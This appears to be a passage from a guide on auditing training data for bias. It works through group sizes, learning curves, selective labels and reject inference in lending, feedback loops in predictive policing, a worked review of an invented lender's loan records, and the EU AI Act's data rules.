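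Reviewers also need to count how many people have each combination of characteristics. A dataset of 1,000 people with 500 women and 200 members of an ethnic minority could contain 200 minority women or none. The groups soon become very small as more characteristics are combined. When Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin type, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. If a model gets all nine right, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 28%, even if the images are a random sample. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared the best and worst results only among groups with at least ten people. A reviewer can do the same, but should report the smaller groups as untested rather than omit them.

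### When more records help

Counting records doesn't tell a reviewer how many are enough. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, approach this by splitting a model's error for each group into three parts, each with a different remedy:

- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is error that arises because the model is too simple to fit the group's pattern. A more flexible model can reduce it.
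- **Variance** is error that arises because a different sample of training records would have produced a different model. More records reduce it.
- **Noise** is error that remains even for the best possible model, because the features don't contain enough information. Reducing it takes new or better features.

A learning curve can help distinguish error caused by variance from error caused by statistical bias or noise. The reviewer trains a trial model on larger and larger parts of the dataset and plots each group's error against its number of records, *n*. Chen and colleagues found that such curves roughly follow *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*, where the first term shrinks as records are added and *δ* is the error that remains with unlimited data.

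Suppose a group has 400 records and an error rate of 15%. The table shows two possible curves, both with a *β* of 0.5.

| Records of the group | Mostly too few records (*α* = 1, *δ* = 10%) | Mostly poor features or model (*α* = 0.2, *δ* = 14%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 16% |
| 400 (current data) | 15% | 15% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 14.2% |

The two cases look the same with the current data, but the reviewer can tell them apart by training on 100 of the 400 records. If the error rises to 20%, collecting more records is probably worthwhile. If it rises only to 16%, the money would be better spent on new features or another model.

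Chen and colleagues tested a model that used American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, but curves fitted to the results suggested that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The gap was largest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. More detailed job categories might narrow that gap. For predicted book ratings, by contrast, collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap altogether.

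The largest group doesn't always get the best predictions. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that leaving people out of the training data often does less harm than researchers assume.

*δ* is hard to estimate from a small dataset, and it doesn't distinguish noise from bias. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually can't measure noise or bias directly, because that would require knowing the best possible model. The curve also assumes that new records come from the same source as the old ones. If all 400 records came from the university town, the curve would predict the value of adding more students, not of adding pensioners. And since the error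 is measured against recorded labels, a falling curve doesn't show that the model's predictions are getting closer to the truth if those labels are wrong.

### The limits of equal numbers

Giving every group the same number of records, as developers often do to address representation bias, doesn't guarantee equal results. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites an experiment in which the Pew Research Center trained several models on equal numbers of pictures of women and men. Every model was at least somewhat more accurate for one sex than the other.

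A model can be less accurate for one group because people in that group vary more in appearance. In FHIBE, models that compare two pictures of a face were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to more varied hairstyles, and they suggest making the models less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of particular groups.

How a developer balances the data matters too. A lender with 950 records of group A and 50 of group B could balance them by deleting 900 records of group A, but its model would then have as little data on group A as on group B. The model would also lose patterns that both groups share. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

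Adding records of group B avoids this loss, but the dataset then no longer matches the target population. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B default, and group B makes up 5% of customers. The overall default rate is 11%, but in a dataset with equal numbers from each group it would be 20%. The lender can correct for this by weighting the records when it estimates overall losses, if it recorded how it chose them.

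### What it costs to collect more

Good data on people are expensive. Sony AI collected 28,703 images for its test set, FHIBE, at an average of $10.75 each, and kept about a third of them. Each image in the set therefore cost about $30, or $74 with the fixed costs of legal services, quality checks and a data platform. These figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. GeoDE, a set of pictures of objects from different regions, cost $1.08 per image. Few developers could afford to build a large training set the way Sony AI built FHIBE.

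The people recorded also take on risks, and they may not be the ones who benefit. Buolamwini and Gebru cite research showing that American police are more likely to stop Black people and run face-recognition searches on them. Adding more pictures of Black people to the training data could reduce false matches, but could also make it easier for the police to track them. Xiang and colleagues warn that collecting more data on marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility". Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the system does, so a reviewer can't assume that more records make a group better off.

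Asking for consent is fairer to the people pictured but makes a dataset less permanent. People in FHIBE can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has promised to replace those pictures where it can. The *Gender Shades* benchmark used public portraits of politicians, but the Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes it because European data-protection law now covers many of the portraits. Collecting no pictures also has a drawback, because developers without a suitable dataset may not check for bias, as Xiang and colleagues note.

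Before anyone asks a group's members for more data, a learning curve can show whether more records are likely to reduce the model's errors for that group. If the aim is only to measure those errors, a few hundred volunteers may be enough, and the developer doesn't need to add their records to the training set. Privacy is still a problem for small groups, because a rare combination of age, ancestry and skin type can identify someone. Sony AI also asked FHIBE's participants about disability and pregnancy, but published only totals for these. This protects the participants, but it prevents outside researchers from using the dataset to check whether a model works less well for disabled people.

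## Outcomes recorded only for people who were selected

A dataset can include everyone in the target population and still lack many of their outcomes. A lender keeps every application, but it sees repayment only from the people it approved. A court sees reoffending only from the defendants it released, and an employer sees job performance only from the candidates it hired. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed.

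Missing outcomes are a different problem from an unbalanced sample. A lender with too few records of pensioners can look for more, but it can't find repayment records for people it rejected, because they never had the loan. Another 10,000 applications decided in the same way would leave the same kinds of people without labels. The lender rejected those people because it expected them to default, so whether a label is missing probably depends on what the label would have been.

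The missing outcomes also affect testing. A lender that tests a model on its past borrowers is testing it only on people it once considered safe. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this overstates how well the model will do on everyone who applies.

### From 6% to 46%

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender approves 600, of whom 60 default. If the lender had approved everyone, the number of defaults could have been anywhere from 60 (6%), if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 460 (46%), if none would have. The records are consistent with every figure in that range, and a million applications with the same proportions would give the same percentage range.

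Only further assumptions or further outcomes can narrow it. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes a limit on how much the odds of default, meaning the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, can differ between approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose for simplicity that all 1,000 applicants have the same recorded features. The approved applicants' odds of default are 1 to 9. If the rejected applicants' odds are at most three times as high, they are at most 3 to 9, which is a default rate of 25%.

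| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Their default rate | Default rate of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 6% to 46% |
| They are no safer than the approved | 10% to 100% | 10% to 46% |
| Their odds differ from those of the approved by a factor of three at most | 3.6% to 25% | 7.4% to 16% |
| Both of these | 10% to 25% | 10% to 16% |
| They are exactly as risky as the approved | 10% | 10% |

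The factor of three doesn't come from the data, so someone has to justify it using knowledge of how the lender made its decisions. A reviewer can also show how much the range depends on this factor. A factor of two gives a range of 8.1% to 13.3%, and a factor of ten gives 6.4% to 27%.

Without assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid, the range of possible default rates for a group is as wide as its rejection rate, so the records are least informative about the groups that the lender rejects most often. Suppose the lender approves 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and 10% of the approved applicants in each group default. Had the lender approved everyone, the default rate would be between 8% and 28% in group A, but between 4% and 64% in group B. A reviewer who saw only the matching 10% figures might wrongly conclude that the groups were equally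 risky.

### When the reasons aren't on file

Suppose 100 applicants have the same income, debts and occupation on file. A loan officer interviews them and learns that 50 have secure jobs and 50 expect to lose theirs. She approves the first 50, of whom two default, and rejects the others, of whom 18 would have defaulted. She doesn't record her reasons. A model trained on the file will predict a default rate of 4% for anyone with these features. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves all 100, it will get 20 defaults instead of the four it expected.

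Most corrections for missing outcomes assume that, among people with the same recorded features, the past decision was unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such labels "missing at random", although the decisions needn't be random. The assumption holds if a lender always followed a scorecard that used only recorded features, but it can fail when staff overrule the scorecard. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject applicants with a county court judgment, a British court's order to pay a debt, even though the scorecard would accept them.

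The corrections also require that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) describes a clear violation at the American loan platform Lending Club. In 2014 the lowest credit score among its funded applications was 662, and 66% of the applications it declined had a lower score. For those applicants, a model can only extrapolate from borrowers with higher scores, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that the extrapolation may be wrong.

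The two requirements are hard to satisfy together. If a lender applies a rigid cut-off, there are no hidden reasons behind its decisions, but it has no borrowers below the cut-off. A loan officer with discretion may approve some people of every kind, but often for reasons she doesn't record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a single answer only by assuming that both requirements hold, and otherwise gives a range.

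### Reject inference

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues describe several common methods:

- **Hard cut-off:** a model trained on approved applicants scores the rejected ones, and the lender labels everyone above a chosen risk as a defaulter. This assumes that the model is right about people unlike those it learned from.
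- **Parcelling:** the lender groups rejected applicants by score and gives each group a higher default rate than approved applicants with similar scores. This assumes that the analyst knows how much higher.
- **Reweighting:** the lender adds no labels, but gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. This assumes that the labels are missing at random.

In the example of 1,000 applicants, an analyst might assume that rejected applicants are one and a half times as likely to default as approved ones. Parcelling would then add 60 defaults, for an overall default rate of 12%. If 30% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the correct rate is 18%, and the lender could not detect the mistake from its own file.

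Checks on these methods can be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used an existing model to score applicants whom the lender had rejected. None scored as low-risk, which the paper takes as evidence that the rejected applicants were risky and that the scorecard can be extended to new applicants. But if the model learned only from approved applicants, its scores can't show how the rejected ones would have repaid. The check measures agreement with past decisions, as the test at St George's did.

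Some statistical methods allow for unrecorded reasons for approval, but they need a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence on approval once one accounts for repayment and the other characteristics. Bücker re-examined an earlier co-written study of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original study had used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no influence on acceptance. But it also had almost no relation to default, with a test statistic of 0.33 where the usual minimum is 10.

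None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked, because only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, and the bank had relied on it heavily when deciding. Bücker shows that this problem follows from how lenders choose characteristics. A lender that chooses them because they predict default will leave out only those that add nothing to the prediction. As a result, the bank's data provide very little information about how selective it was. The odds of acceptance for a good applicant, relative to a bad one with the same recorded characteristics, have a rough 95% range of 1.6 to about 630,000.

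Reject inference can also make a model worse over time. Bücker cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, these methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases the model finds, collapses.

Kozodoi and colleagues had better evidence than most, because their lender had approved some applicants at random. Their own form of reject inference beat the alternatives, but they still concluded that the approach has only "modest potential" to improve a scorecard. Correcting how the model was evaluated was more useful than correcting the training data. Their evaluation method averages a model's performance over many plausible sets of outcomes for the rejected applicants. Using it to decide what share of applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

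### Comparing lenient and strict judges

When several people make the decisions, one may have approved the kind of person another rejected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction.

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 reoffend. To compare a model with the strict judge, a researcher uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk. She then removes the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700 people whose outcomes she knows. If 90 of them reoffended, compared with 120 of those the strict judge released, the model did better at the same release rate.

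The method works even if the judges noticed things that nobody recorded, but it requires random assignment of defendants to judges and a judge who releases many people. It also can't show how the model would handle the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, so the result depends partly on that judge's decisions.

The lenient judge's cases also give a narrower range for the reoffending rate, 18% to 28%, than the 12% to 42% from the strict judge's cases alone. Because the court assigned defendants to the two judges at random, the narrower range applies to both groups, apart from sampling error.

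Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show what is needed to get an exact figure. Among defendants with the same recorded features, how much the choice of judge affects a defendant's chance of release must be unrelated to that defendant's risk. This will often be false. If judges agree about defendants who seem safe in court and disagree about the others, the choice of judge matters most for risky defendants. Chen, Li and Mao call the conditions for an exact figure too strong, and also derive ranges that don't require this condition.

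In a related method, the analyst fills in a bad outcome for a kind of case that experts consistently reject. But experts who share a prejudice will also agree, so this method could build the prejudice into the labels.

### Finding outcomes elsewhere

A lender can sometimes judge the people it turned away by how they repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. This assumes that people who repay one kind of debt would repay another. The method may make rejected mortgage applicants look too safe, because those who kept up with a car loan might have fallen behind if they had also had a mortgage to pay. Applicants with no other debt remain unlabelled.

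If looking up outcomes is expensive, it helps to choose the cases carefully. Mansouri started with loans whose repayment outcomes were known, hid some of those outcomes, and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. Recovering the cases that contributed most to the uncertainty about a model's largest errors removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. A random sample would still be better for a reviewer who wants a simple default rate for all rejected applicants.

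### Approving some people at random

The most direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to approve a few of them. Suppose the lender approves 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random and 12 default. It can estimate that 30% of the 400 would have defaulted, which puts the rate for all 1,000 applicants at 18%. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 12% to 24%, but that is much narrower than 6% to 46%, the range without the sample. The estimate also doesn't depend on why the lender rejected anyone.

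If each default costs £2,000 and each repaid loan earns £300, the lender loses £24,000 on the 12 defaulters and earns £8,400 from the other 28 borrowers, so the information costs it £15,600. It can reduce this cost by giving people just below its threshold a better chance of approval than people far below it, as long as it records each person's chance. Someone approved with a one-in-five chance then counts as five people in the estimate, and someone approved with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty. The estimate doesn't cover anyone who had no chance of approval.

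The lottery also raises an ethical objection, because the lender is giving loans to people it expects to default, and 12 of them end up with debts they can't pay. It rejects 360 similar people only because they lost the lottery. If a court used a similar lottery, the person harmed might be the victim of a new crime, who never agreed to take part.

One reply is that the existing policy harms people too. In this example 28 of the 40 repaid, and without the experiment the lender would have kept rejecting people like them because of a belief it had never tested. The lender could also keep the loans small, tell applicants about the experiment and write off the debts of those who default. This is a reasonable defence for small consumer loans, although rules that require lenders to protect borrowers from unaffordable credit may not permit the experiment. The defence is much weaker for releasing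 defendants, where differences between judges already provide some of the evidence.

### When decisions create the next dataset

A lender that retrains its model on recent borrowers learns nothing new about the people its previous model rejected. If that model wrongly rejected most of a group, the new data will contain few repayments from that group to correct the error. Crime data can have the same gap for places, because police mostly discover crime where they patrol.

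*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A, and black balls for those recorded in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

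Suppose both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer first finds a crime in A, the urn has two red balls and one black, so A's chance of the next patrol rises from a half to two-thirds. More patrols there lead to more records, which lead to more patrols. A's share of patrols eventually settles, but with this starting urn it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, A will get 60% of patrols on average, however long the police collect data.

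Unequal crime rates have an even stronger effect. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols in the model. Under the paper's standard, which allocates patrols in proportion to crime, B should get about 52%.

The fault arises because patrols determine both where the officer looks and how many crimes get recorded there. Ensign and colleagues correct it by discarding more of the records from the district that police visit more often. The table shows how this works when the crime rate is 10% in both districts.

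| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 90% | 10% |
| Crimes found in 1,000 patrols | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records added to the data | 9 | 9 |

The police could also keep every record and divide its weight by the district's share of patrols, much as the lender weights its random approvals. In this model, crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because residents can report them wherever the officer is. Including these crimes in the data weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it.

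The correction depends on the generous assumption that officers and residents record crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work otherwise. For instance, if officers record half of the offences they come across in one district and a quarter in the other, adjusting for the number of patrols still leaves a twofold error.

### Drug crime in Oakland

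Lum and Isaac tested these ideas on real records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as in other areas.

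They then used an algorithm published by the company PredPol to choose places to patrol on each day of 2011, based on the police records. It mostly chose places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added these crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places rose further and further above its predictions for the rest of the city.

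Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, that it doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that the Oakland file did include reports that hadn't led to an arrest. The study used drug crime because it can be compared with health surveys, and most crimes have no such comparison. The feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live, but it does depend on the 20% figure, which was assumed, not measured.

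According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts by that measure, but both could have been sending police to the wrong places.

Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on the two areas with the most recorded incidents in the Oakland data. Estimated drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. When the only data were crimes discovered by patrols, the uncorrected urn model sent nearly all patrols there, while the corrected model came close to 56.7%. Filtering the records before giving them to PredPol's algorithm also moved its predictions towards that share, although they still varied a lot from day to day.

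### What to ask for

A reviewer should ask for the past decision rules, including every threshold and the dates it changed. These rules show which kinds of people had no chance of selection, and therefore where a model would have to extrapolate. Records from a period with a lower threshold are especially useful because they may include outcomes for people the current rule excludes.

She also needs a record of each override, including who made it and why. Overrides don't always draw on knowledge that the model lacks, though staff often defend them that way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Whether or not the overrides were good decisions, the reviewer can't assume the labels are missing at random if the reasons weren't recorded. If the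 organisation also recorded how it assigned cases to staff, she may be able to compare lenient and strict decision-makers. For policing data, the equivalent is a log of where officers patrolled and for how long.

Finally, she should ask for the records of everyone the organisation turned away, with their features as of the decision date. She should check how the file records their missing outcomes, since a blank changed to "no default" will look like a repaid loan. Some organisations delete rejected applications or never pass them to the modelling team. If the file held only the 600 approved borrowers, she would see a default rate of 10% and couldn't calculate that the rate for all applicants could be as high as 46%.

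## How a data review is carried out

A reviewer has to establish what a dataset will be used for before computing anything from it, because an 18-point gap between two groups may be a fault in one project and an accurate description in another. The steps below use an invented example in which a lender has 10,000 past applications for personal loans, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Loan officers decided all of them, and the lender now wants a model to make these decisions.

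### Purpose, origin and label

The reviewer first asks the lender to write down what the model will decide, for whom, and what a good decision would be. This lender wants borrowers who will repay, and it plans to take online applications nationwide. Its past applications all came from branches in two cities, so the file may not resemble the target population. Existing customers can also be a misleading reference. Chhun and colleagues give the extreme case of an insurer that accepts only men. Its prices could treat men and women identically on paper, but that equal treatment would have no practical effect.

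Next she traces the history of the records. She learns that twelve officers made the decisions between 2019 and 2023, that the lender dropped a minimum-income rule in 2021, and that it moved its files to a new computer system in 2022. Any of these could have changed what the records contain or mean.

The label in the file, "approved", records an officer's opinion. Repayment is closer to the lender's purpose, but the file has it only for the 5,640 people whom the officers approved. To test the officers' opinions before choosing between the two labels, the reviewer has two experienced colleagues reread 400 refused applications from each group, with names and addresses removed. They would have approved 20 from group A (5%) and 60 from group B (15%). With samples of this size, the true difference is probably between 6 and 14 percentage points.

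Lending standards may have loosened since 2019, which would explain some reversals in both groups, but not three times as many in group B unless the looser standards favoured that group. For simplicity, suppose the colleagues also reread a sample of approved applications and agreed with every decision.

### Features and coverage

For each feature, the reviewer asks what the officers meant by it, whether it meant the same thing in both groups, and how often it is missing. She also checks whether the lender will know its value when someone applies. For example, a column counting reminder letters would predict default very well in past records, but a new applicant has not received any.

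The reviewer then tests how well the other features predict each person's group. If they predict it with an AUC of 0.85, for example, mostly because of postcode and occupation, she has to ask whether each of these two features has a link to repayment that justifies its use.

Two thousand records of group B might include only 40 people over 65. If officers approved 42% of those 40, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. Chhun and colleagues held workshops with French banks and insurers in 2025 and found that the firms almost always compared groups by one characteristic at a time. A model can treat men and women alike overall and still put women under 25 at a serious disadvantage, so the researchers encourage firms to combine characteristics where they have enough data. They also warn against relying on the common minimum of 30 people per group, because the number needed depends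 on the size of the gap a firm wants to detect.

### Comparing the groups

The officers approved 60% of group A (4,800 approvals and 3,200 refusals) and 42% of group B (840 approvals and 1,160 refusals). Software for checking datasets, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, computes several figures from counts like these before anyone trains a model.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | (8,000 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000 | 0.60 |
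| Difference in approval rates | 0.60 − 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.42 ÷ 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Demographic disparity | 1,160 ÷ 4,360 − 840 ÷ 5,640 | 0.117 |

Class imbalance is 0 when both groups have the same number of records and 1 when group B has none. It does not depend on the officers' decisions. If one in five people in the target population belongs to group B, a representative sample will have a class imbalance of 0.6.

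The ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule. Demographic disparity is group B's share of all refusals (26.6%) minus its share of all approvals (14.9%), and would be zero if the approval rates were equal. The last three figures all reflect the same difference in approval rates, so they are not separate warnings.

The groups' incomes differ, so the reviewer splits the file by income.

| Annual income | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved |
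|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 or more | 5,000 | 75% | 600 | 70% |
| Under £30,000 | 3,000 | 35% | 1,400 | 30% |

Within each income band, the gap is 5 points. If group B had group A's mix of incomes but kept its own approval rates in each band, officers would have approved 55% of its members. The difference in income mix therefore accounts arithmetically for 13 of the 18 points.

Conditional demographic disparity puts this comparison into one number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* as a standard statistic for European discrimination cases. The reviewer calculates the demographic disparity *DD* within each band *i* and averages the results, weighting each band by its number of applicants *n*ᵢ:

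*CDD* = (*n*₁*DD*₁ + *n*₂*DD*₂ + …) ÷ *n*

Here the disparity is 0.025 among the 5,600 people with higher incomes and 0.049 among the 4,400 with lower incomes. The weighted average is 0.036, less than a third of the original 0.117.

Each figure needs a margin of error. For a difference between two approval rates *p* in groups of size *n*, the 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus

1.96 × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B).

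The overall gap of 18 points has an interval of 15.6 to 20.4. The 5-point gap among people with higher incomes is less certain, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.9, because it is based on only 600 members of group B.

Chhun and colleagues recommend that when firms find no significant gap, they also report the smallest gap they could have detected. With only 100 records of group B, the true gap would have to be about 14 points for this reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing many subgroups also raises the risk of a false alarm. In a perfectly fair dataset, testing 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one.

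### One file, three explanations

None of these figures identifies a cause. At least three histories would have produced exactly the same 840 approvals and 1,160 refusals in group B:

- The officers applied one fair rule correctly, and 42% of group B's applicants met it.
- In truth 60% met the rule, as in group A, but the officers wrongly refused three in ten of those who did.
- Originally 2,900 members of group B applied and the officers correctly approved 1,740 of them, or 60%. The move to the new computer system then lost 900 of the approved records.

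Three kinds of bias are possible here, and their remedies have little in common. If the rule was fair and the records are accurate, any unfairness lies in the applicants' circumstances, which would be historical bias. Wrongful refusals are measurement bias in the label, and lost records are representation bias.

Splitting by income doesn't rule out bias either. A small conditional disparity shows that officers treated people with similar recorded incomes similarly. It doesn't show that the incomes are correct or that a £30,000 threshold makes sense, and it can hide historical bias in the incomes, as in the savings example. In this case the reviewer would learn more from the blind rereading and a search for the old system's backups than from another statistic.

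### Finding out who belongs to which group

A reviewer can compare groups only if she knows who belongs to them. The firms in the French workshops mostly had data on sex, age and place of residence, along with health data for some insurance products, so they could compare men with women but couldn't check for disparities by ethnic origin.

One solution is to ask applicants their ethnic origin. Where lenders can't, as under American rules for most consumer credit, researchers and regulators often estimate it from surname and address, usually by combining census statistics on both. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, so the odds that the applicant belongs to group B are 1.5 to 1. If members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, dividing the odds by three gives 0.5 to 1, or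 a one-in-three probability. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is false if families with the same origins tend to settle near each other.

Blattner and Nelson relied on estimates of this kind in their study of credit scores. Mistakes about individuals may matter little in such a study if they are rare and random, but they can distort a comparison in either direction. The table shows two possible results when an estimate puts 400 members of group B into group A and 400 of group A into group B.

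| | True groups | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 60% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Group B approved | 42% | 45.6% | 38% |
| Gap | 18 points | 13.5 points | 23 points |

Random errors mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. In the last column, the misplaced members of group B live in richer neighbourhoods where most residents belong to group A, and officers approved 60% of these misplaced members. The misplaced members of group A live in poorer neighbourhoods, and officers approved 40% of them. The estimate therefore groups people partly by wealth, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

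A lender can measure the errors in its estimates of applicants' ethnic origin by asking a random sample of applicants and comparing their answers. It also needs to check who declined to answer. The lender should use even good estimates only to compare groups, not to make decisions about individual applicants.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes much of this review compulsory for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or select job candidates. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service.

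The European Commission's *Article 10* page covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must consider where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the data was prepared, including labelling and cleaning. They must also state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. A lender that trained a model on officers' decisions would have to state that it treats approval as a measure of creditworthiness, which is the assumption it is most likely to leave unexamined.

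Article 10 also requires providers to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take suitable measures against them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose, but the law sets no numerical limit for any of the figures above. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules, though Chhun and colleagues note that the work is behind schedule. They also argue that the duty to examine bias must extend to a system's outputs, because nobody can judge a dataset's effects without considering what a model does with it.

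Checking for ethnic disparities can conflict with data-protection law, which restricts the processing of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are protected characteristics but not special categories, so a lender can usually use them for a review under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a narrow permission to use special-category data to check for bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission in a new Article 4a.

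Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may process special categories of data only "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect people's identities, for instance by replacing names with codes.
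- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others wouldn't do.

The invented lender would first have to consider alternatives. It might argue that estimates from surnames are too inaccurate, since they could make an 18-point gap appear as 13.5 or 23 points. The estimates may also fall under the restriction, because data-protection law covers data that reveal ethnic origin. Under the deletion rule, the lender may have to collect the group data again to repeat the comparison if it retrains its model two years later.

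Article 4a also extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. For example, a bank that buys a scoring model can test it for ethnic disparities under the same conditions. The article doesn't require these organisations to look for bias. It keeps the strict-necessity test, which the National Law Review reports the EU's data-protection authorities had asked for in January 2026.

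The high-risk duties for credit and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can look for bias before the duties begin. Existing laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

### The decision and the written record

Once the reviewer has reported, someone with authority over the project has to decide what to do with the data. Chhun and colleagues object to the common practice of leaving such questions to data scientists, because they involve the firm's strategy and its responsibility to customers. There are four main options:

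- **Use the data** if the remaining faults are small enough for the stated purpose.
- **Repair them** if the reviewer knows the fault and has evidence from outside the file to guide the correction.
- **Collect again** if the right people or outcomes are missing and the organisation can get them.
- **Abandon the project** if no available label is close enough to what the organisation wants to know, or if a good enough dataset would cost more than the system is worth.

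Different parts of a dataset may need different treatment. This lender could restore any lost records from backups and use repayment instead of "approved" as the label. It would have to approve some applicants at random to learn about those it now refuses, and collect online applications before using the model nationally. Such decisions are easier to make honestly if the lender agrees beforehand what result would lead it to stop.

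The written record lets others check these choices. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. The document answers a set of questions grouped under seven headings.

| Heading | What it asks | Possible entry for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and for what purpose? | Branch staff kept it to administer loans, not to train a model |
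| Composition | What does each record describe? What is missing or wrong? | One application; repayment missing for 4,360 refused applicants |
| Collection | How, when and from whom did the data come? Did people know or consent? | Two cities, 2019–2023; applicants knew only about the loan decision |
| Preparation | What did anyone clean, fill in or label? Does the raw version survive? | Records moved in 2022; backups not yet checked |
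| Uses | What tasks is it suitable or unsuitable for? | Unsuitable for copying officers' decisions |
| Distribution | Who else may have it, and on what terms? | Nobody outside the lender |
| Maintenance | Who corrects and updates it? | The credit-risk team, each quarter |

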